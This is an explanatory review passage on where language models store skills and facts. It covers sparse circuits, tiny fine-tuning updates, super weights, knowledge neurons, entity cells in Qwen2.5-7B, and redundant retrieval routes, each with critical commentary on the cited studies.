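Ahmad and colleagues also report that they could flip the model's choice of pronoun every time by changing a few directions, but only if they amplified them. When they gave the masculine directions the values typical of feminine prompts, only 8.9% of the "he" predictions flipped at normal strength, while all of them flipped at five times that strength.

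### Training a model to have small circuits

Developers can also train a model so that small circuits are likely to form. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few hidden coordinates, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

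Researchers tested models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

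The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Understanding a circuit in this much detail let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause errors, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar method.

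Even so, these experiments show only that training can produce compact circuits, and ordinary models may not have them. The sixteenfold difference is evidence that ordinary models use more connections to make the same choices. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly finds that many individual weights have a clear role in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to replace the most capable models.

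### Learning along a few random directions

A keep-only test examines a skill that the model already has. To find out how much of a model must change when it learns something, researchers restrict what training can adjust. One method writes the model's weights as

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *Pz*

where *θ*₀ is the list of original weights, *z* is a short list of *d* trainable numbers and *P* is a fixed random matrix. If *d* is 200, training can turn only 200 dials, but each dial shifts every weight in the model by its own fixed amount. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest *d* that reaches 90% of the score from training all the weights.

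Aghajanyan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 200 numbers were enough for RoBERTa to learn to recognise paraphrases, as *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* recounts. "Enough" meant reaching 90% of the score the model gets when all its weights are trained, which is a lenient criterion. RoBERTa scores about 89% on this task with full training, so it needed only about 80%. Always giving the more common answer scores 68%, so a model could meet the criterion with little more than half of the improvement over that baseline that full training brings.

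Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, looked for better directions than random ones. They fine-tuned all the weights, saving the model after each pass through the data. They then extracted the main directions in which the weights had moved and retrained the original model along only those directions. The table shows average scores on eight language tasks. In every row, they also trained the token embeddings and the final classifier.

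| What they trained in the model's layers | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Nothing | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| 32 numbers per layer, random directions | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| 32 numbers per layer, directions from the earlier run | 81.2 | 84.4 |

(For the largest task, they used 64 numbers per layer.)

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the directions came from an earlier run that had already solved the task, so they pointed to the solution. Zhang and colleagues also built a set of eight directions, one from a saved model for each of eight tasks. BERT averaged 82.5 with all eight, 76.5 without the direction from the task it was learning, and 70.8 with random directions. About half of the advantage over random directions therefore came from having solved the same task before.

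Zhang and colleagues also identified the weights that this training changed most, about 0.3% of the weights in BERT's layers. With those weights set to zero, BERT performed at or near chance on most of the tasks, even after full fine-tuning. They think these weights are crucial for task-specific knowledge. But 37 of the 120 weights in their sample are scaling factors from normalisation steps, even though scaling factors make up a tiny share of a layer's weights. Setting a scaling factor to zero removes most of what a hidden coordinate carries at that point, so the damage may resemble what Kovaleva and colleagues saw when they disabled BERT's outliers.

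### Thirteen numbers in a model of seven billion

Much smaller updates have since worked in larger models. Most build on LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. In the simplest case, each thin matrix is a single vector. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, −1) by the row (3, 1) gives a full table of values:

| | First input | Second input |
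|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 1 |
| Second output | 6 | 2 |
| Third output | −3 | −1 |

If training adds *z* times this table to a weight matrix, the single number *z* changes all six weights. The change has rank one because it responds to the input along one direction and changes the output along one direction. But each direction can involve every coordinate, so in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, one trained number can alter nearly 17 million weights. A low-dimensional update therefore doesn't mean that learning is confined to a few coordinates.

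Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this idea to its limit with a method called TinyLoRA:

*W*(new) = *W* + *UΣ*(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ

*U*, *Σ* and *V* contain the strongest singular directions of the original matrix, and each *P* is a small, fixed random matrix that mixes them. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, which many matrices can share. In Qwen2.5-7B, the method acts on 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers.

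Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training just one added about four points. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct answers. When they instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, it scored only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that imitation makes a model learn the exact wording of each solution, most of which is irrelevant, whereas a right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit per attempt.

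Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to contain the methods of school mathematics, so the update must mostly bring out abilities the model already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, since Llama models needed larger updates to do equally well.

The gain of 15 points may also overstate how much the model learned. Another table in the same paper lists the model's GSM8K score as 88.2% before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems. A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester words the prompt and extracts the answer, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The average over six tests, most of them harder, is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with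 all 7.6 billion trained, so training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training them all.

With so few numbers to set, good values can be found without calculating gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) scored each setting they tried on a batch of mathematics problems, fitted a smooth surface to the scores and used it to choose the next setting. In ten models from four families, this search generally matched or beat reinforcement learning when there were four or fewer numbers to set.

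For the models with seven or eight billion parameters, the search needed about 2,000 answers on average to exceed the final accuracy that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000. This comparison uses the model's most likely answer to each problem, which the search can optimise directly but reinforcement learning can't. Good settings are therefore easy to find, and tiny updates work with more than one training method.

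### Training only the largest weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag tested whether a model can learn a task when only its most important weights are trained. They first zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had found by looking for spikes in activations. They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

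| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and even more in OLMo-7B, but OLMo-7B still answered most questions correctly. As in Wesel's test of Qwen3-MoE, the model could still rank fixed answers when it could no longer predict text well.

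In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights, which did no harm. This shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. They conclude that super weights don't exist in all language models, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't search those five models for spikes. Two of the five were Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-3B, in which Qin and colleagues found four units that ruin the model when masked together.

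They then fine-tuned the OLMo models on ARC-Easy, allowing only certain weights to change.

| Weights trained | Trainable numbers | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Largest | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Largest | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Largest and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random positions in feed-forward output matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
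| LoRA on the same kind of matrix | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |
| LoRA on attention matrices | 2.1 million (OLMo-1B) | 66.88% | 77.3% |

Training the largest weights reduced both models to chance accuracy, and training 8,192 of them was no better. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved OLMo-1B by 3.5 points, so the failure isn't just due to training few weights. This control is the most informative part of the study, but Subramanian and colleagues ran it only once, in one model.

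Subramanian and colleagues call all 4,096 trained weights super weights, although zeroing just two is enough to ruin OLMo-1B. Most of the 4,096 are probably just large. They suggest the collapse comes from a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which leads to a large, destabilising update. Training changed the 4,096 weights by 8% on average and by up to 31%.

A simpler explanation is that the learning rate was too high for these weights. Subramanian and colleagues used one rate for every method, whereas Morris and colleagues tried seven and kept the best for each size of update. With a low enough rate, the largest weights would barely change and accuracy would stay near 60.65%. The collapse therefore shows that training these weights this way damages the model, but they may still be able to learn.

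LoRA's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. Over ten repeated runs, LoRA on the attention matrices averaged 62.90% in OLMo-1B, lower than the single run with random weights. In OLMo-7B it averaged 66.05%, well below the untrained model. The paper doesn't explain why these averages are so far from the scores in the table.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether LoRA's updates contain critical weights of their own. They found the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most and kept them fixed during training. OLMo-1B's accuracy was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% when none were fixed. The largest changes in an update therefore seem to be replaceable, unlike a model's super weights.

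### Important parts and teachable parts

A part can be essential for an existing skill even if adjusting it is a poor way to teach the model a new one. In the imaginary machine, the power supply is necessary for naming capitals, but adjusting its voltage won't teach the machine another country's capital. Super weights may be similar, because they help produce nearly constant values that the whole model relies on. Changing one affects how the model processes every text, whereas learning a task usually requires the model to respond differently to different texts.

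Conversely, training a few weights can improve a model even if it would work almost as well without them. Llama-7B barely suffered from losing 7,000 large weights, so zeroing 4,096 random ones in OLMo-1B would probably do little harm, yet training that many was enough to improve its answers. A successful update shows where a model can learn something, but its existing skills may be stored elsewhere.

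## Are individual facts held by particular neurons?

A model that has learned that Dublin is the capital of Ireland could store this fact in one place or spread it over many weights that also help store other facts. Several research groups have searched for neurons that store individual facts, looking in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

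### Neurons as keys and values

Computers often store data as pairs of a key and a value, so that looking up the key returns the value. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward blocks work in a similar way. If *k* is a neuron's input vector and *v* its output vector, the block computes

*FF*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*·*kᵢ*) *vᵢ*, summed over all neurons *i*

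where *f* is ReLU in the model they studied, whose neurons have one input vector instead of Llama's two. The key detects a pattern in the text so far, and the value makes certain next words more likely.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether individual neurons respond to recognisable patterns in text, using a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 random neurons, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 passages that activated it most. The student found at least one for every neuron. In the early layers the passages usually shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the later layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

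Few of these neurons looked like entries for a single fact, though. Each had 3.6 patterns on average. One neuron responded to passages ending in "press", whether they were about pressing a button or about newspapers. Geva and colleagues also compared the word that each neuron's value scored highest with the word that actually followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two matched in only 3.5% of the neurons in any layer at most, though that is thousands of times the rate expected by chance.

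The block's prediction usually didn't come from a single neuron either. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of passages, the block's top word differed from every individual neuron's top word. When a neuron's top word did match the block's, it was usually a common word like "the". So a query to this memory retrieves hundreds of values at once, and the block adds them up.

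Results from newer models are similar. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers using neuron activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B detected properties of a text with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for classifiers using the features of a sparse autoencoder. However, a version of the model with random, untrained weights reached 79.8%, so most of this score is weak evidence of what the neurons learned in training. A second test is more relevant to localisation. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons on each token, these accounted for 16% of the variation in the block's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B.

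### Looking for the neurons behind a fact

A block may combine hundreds of neurons and still depend on just a few of them for a particular fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for those few in BERT-base, which has 36,864 neurons. They gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron by its effect on the probability of the right answer:

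score = *a* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(*ta*) d*t*

Here *a* is the neuron's normal activation, *P*(*z*) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is *z*, and *P*′ is the slope of *P*. The method, called integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to *a* and adds up the slopes along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Adding up the slopes of a curve gives its total rise, so the score equals *P*(*a*) − *P*(0), the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. If the probability of "Dublin" is 60% with the neuron at its normal value and 50% with it at zero, the score is 0.10.

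A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of a sentence rather than to the fact. To filter out such neurons, the researchers used an average of nearly nine paraphrases of each fact. For each paraphrase, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, then kept only those selected in at least 70% of the paraphrases. For Ireland's capital, this left one neuron in layer 9 and one in layer 10.

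"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT, across 27,738 facts. The researchers adjusted the selection threshold, initially 70%, for each type of fact until the average fell between two and five, so the number isn't a discovery about BERT. A looser threshold would have produced a higher average.

What the chosen neurons did is more informative:

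| Change to the chosen neurons | Neurons chosen by score | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The figures are average relative changes in the probability of the right answer. A 29% fall would take a probability of 60% to about 43%, so BERT would often still answer correctly. Part of the fall is also due to the method, which selects neurons because zeroing them lowers this probability. Still, just four neurons out of nearly 37,000 had a consistent effect across types of fact.

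Two facts of different types, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of only 0.09 of these neurons. Two facts of the same type shared an average of 1.23, more than a quarter of a fact's neurons, so some of the neurons probably respond to a type of fact, such as capitals in general.

The neurons' activations fit this too. Among sentences that mention both Ireland and Dublin, the Irish neurons were most active on ones like "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", with activations around 6, compared with only 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin the most iconic destination in Ireland. So they don't simply promote the word "Dublin" wherever it fits. But they could be responding to the phrase "capital and largest city of", which isn't specific to Ireland.

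### Grammar passes the same test

If the method finds neurons only where a model stores facts, it should fail for things that are not facts. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", running the search on 283 pairs of one of these words and a noun.

The method traced grammatical number to two neurons. A neuron in layer 9 appeared in every combination with "these" or "those". A neuron in layer 10 appeared in 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of combinations with "that". Neither neuron appeared for the opposite number.

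Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of words that hadn't been used to find it, such as "both" and "several". But it did the same to "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but doesn't require them, since "scattered rioting" is correct English. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar.

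Zeroing these neurons changed few actual choices. In the most affected test, BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Facts were not much easier to change. In earlier work that Niu and colleagues cite, editing facts through knowledge neurons made the model give the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and data.

They also examined ROME, an editing method that changes a feed-forward block's weights. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They think feed-forward blocks hold "token expression patterns", which make certain words follow others, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

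Finding a few influential neurons can't by itself show that they hold a fact, because the same search also succeeds for the choice between "this" and "these". This grammar result doesn't show that facts are spread out, since grammatical number could have its own neurons too. How we interpret the failed edits depends on what we mean by knowledge. A model might store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada. Changing the first would then leave the second intact, and both could still be local. But a person who believed that Canada's capital was Rome would accept both "The capital of Canada is Rome" and "Rome is the capital of Canada", so these separate links would be a much more limited kind of knowledge than ours.

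### The same neurons for nearly every fact

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the method to the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons, and listed the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. If the highest-ranked neurons held particular facts, the lists for "Paris" and "Jupiter" should have differed more.

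Setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh explains that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the", so removing them lets through the answer that earlier parts of the model have supplied. He compares them to highway signs, because changing a sign redirects drivers even though the sign doesn't contain their destination.

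He also added up the contributions of the block's other neurons, about 3,040, on 160 factual prompts. The correct word ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly those where the context leaves few options, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

These results call for caution about the method more than they refute its findings in BERT. They come from only twenty prompts and one layer of a small model from 2019. The last block would add little by retrieving a fact that earlier layers have already supplied. The neurons identified in BERT also overlapped far less between facts, and Balogh leaves open whether they store anything.

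The rise in probability is also odd, because under Dai and colleagues' formula, setting a single neuron with a high positive score to zero lowers the answer's probability. Neurons that suppress the answer have negative scores. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their scores, or the neurons may interact when twenty are set to zero together.

*ACE* (2025) comes closer to the original claim. On multi-step questions in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, information built up across many neurons, but producing the right final word depended on a small set. The test removed 27 neurons whose output vectors favour the right word. Removing such neurons should make that word less likely wherever the fact came from, so the test identifies neurons that help produce the output. Accordingly, *ACE* treats the last layers as producing answers and not as the main store of knowledge.

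### When two rankings disagree

A neuron can be informative about an answer without having much influence on it. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared the two properties in five models. The models read a website's name and its internet address, and then had to repeat one of them. The researchers ranked "neurons", meaning single dimensions of an attention head's output, by how much the answer's probability fell without the neuron, and separately by how well the neuron's activation revealed whether the model was doing this task.

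The same neuron topped both rankings in only one model, Qwen3.5-4B. In three others, the top neurons were in the same attention head but at different dimensions, and in Qwen3.5-9B they were in different heads. Kadir and colleagues then built detectors for the task from the neuron with the largest effect in each model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these detectors scored between 0.665 and 1.000 on familiar data. On records from another source, three of the five fell below 0.5, while detectors using whole heads stayed above 0.97.

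This experiment provides little evidence about stored facts, because the answer was in the prompt. Like the hidden state, the output of a standard attention head has no fixed axes, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the experiment shows that the earlier distinction between readable and necessary parts also matters for single units.

### Entity cells

The strongest recent case for localisation concerns whole entities rather than single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons that, like the grandmother cell, each respond to one person, place or thing.

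They took 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and put each into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation on the last token of the name and expressed it as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. A neuron's stability score for an entity is:

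*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

The score is higher for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. Suppose one neuron has *z* values of 18, 20 and 22 on three phrases about Obama, and another has 0, 20 and 40. Both average 20, but the first scores about 245 and the second about 24. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the entity's candidate cell.

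In Qwen2.5-7B, 198 of the 200 candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. The search covered all the layers, so this concentration comes from the model. The two exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

### Flipping a cell's sign

To test whether the model uses these cells, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a factor *α*, which they lowered from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model recalled facts about the entity relative to how it handles unfamiliar names. Setting *α* to −3 for the Obama cell reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996 and the model still wrote fluently. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed the test, which required the change to substantially damage recall of the cell's own entity without destabilising the model.

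The selectivity is impressive, whereas removing the critical units in earlier sections impaired the model across the board. But the researchers take the result as evidence that the cells are necessary, and flipping a cell's sign can't establish that. Suppose the early layers mark a name as Obama's by writing a total of 10 along some direction, with the cell contributing 4 and other neurons contributing 6.

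| Factor *α* | From the cell | From other neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 (masking) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| −3 | −12 | 6 | −6 |

Masking the neuron leaves more than half of the signal, which may be enough for recall. Scaling the neuron by −3 cancels the other neurons' contributions and reverses the total, so recall would collapse even if the model could recall the fact well without that neuron.

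Masking alone would be the proper test of necessity, but Yona and colleagues don't state a result for it. It appears only as one point on their curve for Obama, and they don't say how many of the 131 cells would pass with a factor of zero. Their experiment therefore shows that these cells can selectively block access to an entity, but leaves open whether the model needs them.

### Injecting a cell

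The second experiment tested sufficiency. The researchers replaced the name in a question with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden state at X to an average over many entities. They then set one cell, such as Obama's, to

activation = *m* + *α*(*v* − *m*)

where *m* is the cell's value in the average state and *v* its value when the model reads the real name. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

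The second test covered the 131 cells that had passed the first, with two questions each. Even with the real name in place, the model answered only 109 of these 262 questions correctly. On those 109, injecting the right cell produced a correct answer in 63.3% of cases. Using the average state alone did so in 1.8% of cases, as did injecting another entity's cell. Using several cells instead of one helped with only one more entity.

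The strength *α* calls for some caution because the researchers tried nine values from 1 to 200 for each entity and kept the best. A value of 200 moves the cell's activation 200 times as far from its average-state value as the real name moves it, which never happens in ordinary use. Keeping the best of nine also makes success more likely, but if a wrong cell succeeded 1.8% of the time at every strength, at least one of the nine attempts would succeed at most about 16% of the time. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

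The result shows sufficiency only in a weak sense, because the rest of the network was still running. The question supplied the word "spouse", the average state already marked X as some entity, and all the later layers were intact. Scoring only the first token may also exaggerate success, because a cell might make words associated with Obama more likely even if the model hasn't computed the answer.

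### Other models and less famous names

Entity cells were much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 family. The table uses a different measure of success, based on how much of the answer's normal probability the injection restored, and allows up to five cells per entity.

| Model | Cells that passed the sign-flip test, of 200 | Entities for which injection worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 of 131 |
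| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 of 37 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 of 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 of 40 |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both tests succeeded for only 5 of the original 200 entities. OLMo-7B did better at injection, but flipping the sign of its Obama cell also harmed recall of facts about the control entity. Qwen3-8B gave weaker and noisier results than Qwen2.5, though both come from the same developer.

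Further training made little difference. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the original for 190 entities, and 123 cells passed the sign-flip test. Entity cells therefore seem to be a stable property of one model family, and the researchers suggest that its training data may be the cause.

All 200 entities are popular, and Yona and colleagues also found reliable cells more often for the most popular ones. A model could hardly have a separate cell for everything it knows about. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, while the English Wikipedia has about seven million articles. Most entities must therefore share neurons, and Hinton and colleagues expected distributed codes to do better than local ones in that situation.

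### A cell for a person or for a name?

An entity cell might respond to a name rather than to what the name refers to. To check this, Yona and colleagues repeated their search with other forms of some names. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. These cells therefore respond to more than one particular string of letters.

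However, in their full list, "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share a cell, as do "Madrid" and the football club "Atlético de Madrid", and "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses only the last token of the name. The Madrid cell passed the sign-flip test for both the city and the club, so it can't be what distinguishes them.

The list also includes "Georgia", "Paul" and the film title "Up", whose cells all passed. A phrase like "The origin of Georgia" could refer to the country or the American state, so the cell for "Georgia" may not distinguish between them. It seems that these cells identify a familiar name across spellings and languages, but that other parts of the model sometimes determine which person, place or work the name refers to.

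Plaut and McClelland's objection to grandmother cells applies here too. A neuron that responds to Obama in a few dozen phrases might also respond to many things nobody tested. Injecting the wrong entity's neuron doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that one neuron can't replace another.

The hidden state as a whole gives better evidence that models recognise entities. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues measured whether five models represent mentions of the same entity similarly and keep mentions of different entities apart. They found that the models identify entities effectively. A hidden state can distinguish entities by combining many neurons, whether or not any single neuron is dedicated to one entity.

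### An address or a store?

An entity cell could work like a card in a library catalogue. Destroying the card for a book on Irish history makes the book hard to find, and having the card is enough to get the book as long as the library is open, but the card contains no Irish history. Similarly, the cell would identify who or what the text is about, and other weights would hold the facts. Yona and colleagues favour this reading and describe the cells as access points to "distributed factual circuits".

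The structure of a neuron gives some support to the view that it represents an entity rather than a single fact. Since a neuron's output vector is fixed, the Obama neuron writes in the same direction whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, and later parts of the model must combine that output with the rest of the question to reach different answers. Flipping the neuron's sign should therefore damage many facts about Obama together, whereas if it stored only his marriage, the model would lose that fact and still know his birthplace.

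But the neuron may also store facts itself, rather than serving only as an address. Its output vector has 3,584 coordinates, enough to hold several facts in superposition, with one direction for "Michelle" and another for "Hawaii". Later attention heads could then select the direction relevant to the question.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers could inject the Obama cell at X as before, but keep the outputs of all later feed-forward blocks at X as they were for the average entity. If the model still answered "Michelle", the cell's own vector would probably contain the fact. If it answered "Michelle" only when the later blocks ran normally, those blocks would be supplying something the cell lacks. A negative result would need checking against the real name, because freezing the blocks might disrupt recall in some other way.

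Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons in BERT at the position where the model fills in the answer, and found most of them in the last layers. These neurons might hold the link between Ireland and Dublin, or they might help to express an answer that other parts of the model had already found. Neither their activity nor the fall in the answer's probability when they are set to zero shows which is true. A small fall is also ambiguous because the model may have another way to retrieve the same fact.

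The philosophical paper *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) proposes that both kinds of knowledge neurons are "local points of causal exposure within a broader distributed structure". On this view, a neuron can be a good place to interfere with a fact even though the fact depends on much else. This fits the evidence from BERT and Qwen2.5-7B better than the idea of one fact per neuron, but it is hard to refute because almost any result short of complete storage in one neuron would be consistent with it. Researchers have to trace a fact from the name in the question to the word in the answer to find out how much else it depends on.

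## Does a fact have one route through the model or several?

In the imaginary machine with two arithmetic chips, removing either chip had no effect because the other took over. Likewise, if a part of a model seemed harmless to remove in the experiments so far, it could be useless, or another part could have replaced it. Even a partial replacement would make the removed part look less important than it is.

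### Two parts that hide each other

Suppose a model can find the capital of Ireland through part A or part B.

| Parts masked | Probability of "Dublin" |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A | 88% |
| B | 87% |
| A and B | 5% |

Masking A alone lowers performance by 2 percentage points and masking B alone lowers it by 3, but masking both lowers it by 85. If B is already masked, masking A lowers performance by 82 points, so A's measured importance depends almost entirely on whether B is masked.

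When a model has several routes to a fact and any one of them is enough, engineers call the arrangement an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that corrupting parts of a working model can't recover a complete OR gate, while restoring parts of a corrupted model can. Most methods for finding circuits corrupt parts of a working model, so they tend to miss some of the routes.

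In one well-studied task, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's lead over the other is 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

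Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any test of individual parts in the intact model. They therefore measured each head's effect with the three main heads present and again with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so the method finds substitutes for particular heads.

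### Tracing Angela Merkel's mother tongue

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for alternative routes to facts. One example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German".

They first find the layer by which the model has finished processing the name. They take the name's hidden state after a given layer and copy it into every later layer, so that those layers no longer process the name but still process the other words. The route ends at the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in their illustration.

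They then look for layers that the route can skip, using a second prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". They feed Merkel's starting vectors directly into a later layer and give the skipped layers the values from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's name in the skipped layers. In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 produces "German". From layer 4, the name can go straight to layer 8. The search always takes the longest jump that works, and stops when the name needs no more processing.

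To find an alternative route, they repeated the search and let the route end at any layer, including layers far beyond the normal end point. They tested each of two models on 2,000 facts that it could answer correctly.

| Average or share of facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the main route | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Layer where the main route ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Facts with a different working route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
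| Steps in the alternative route | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer where the alternative route ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Facts with a working hybrid route | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The starting vectors count as a step, so the average main route uses about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A hybrid joins the beginning of the main route to the end of the alternative route. Hybrids worked for about a third of the facts, so in those cases the later layers of the alternative route can use the output of the main route's earlier layers.

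The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of the main routes skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, where most main routes are an unbroken run of early layers.

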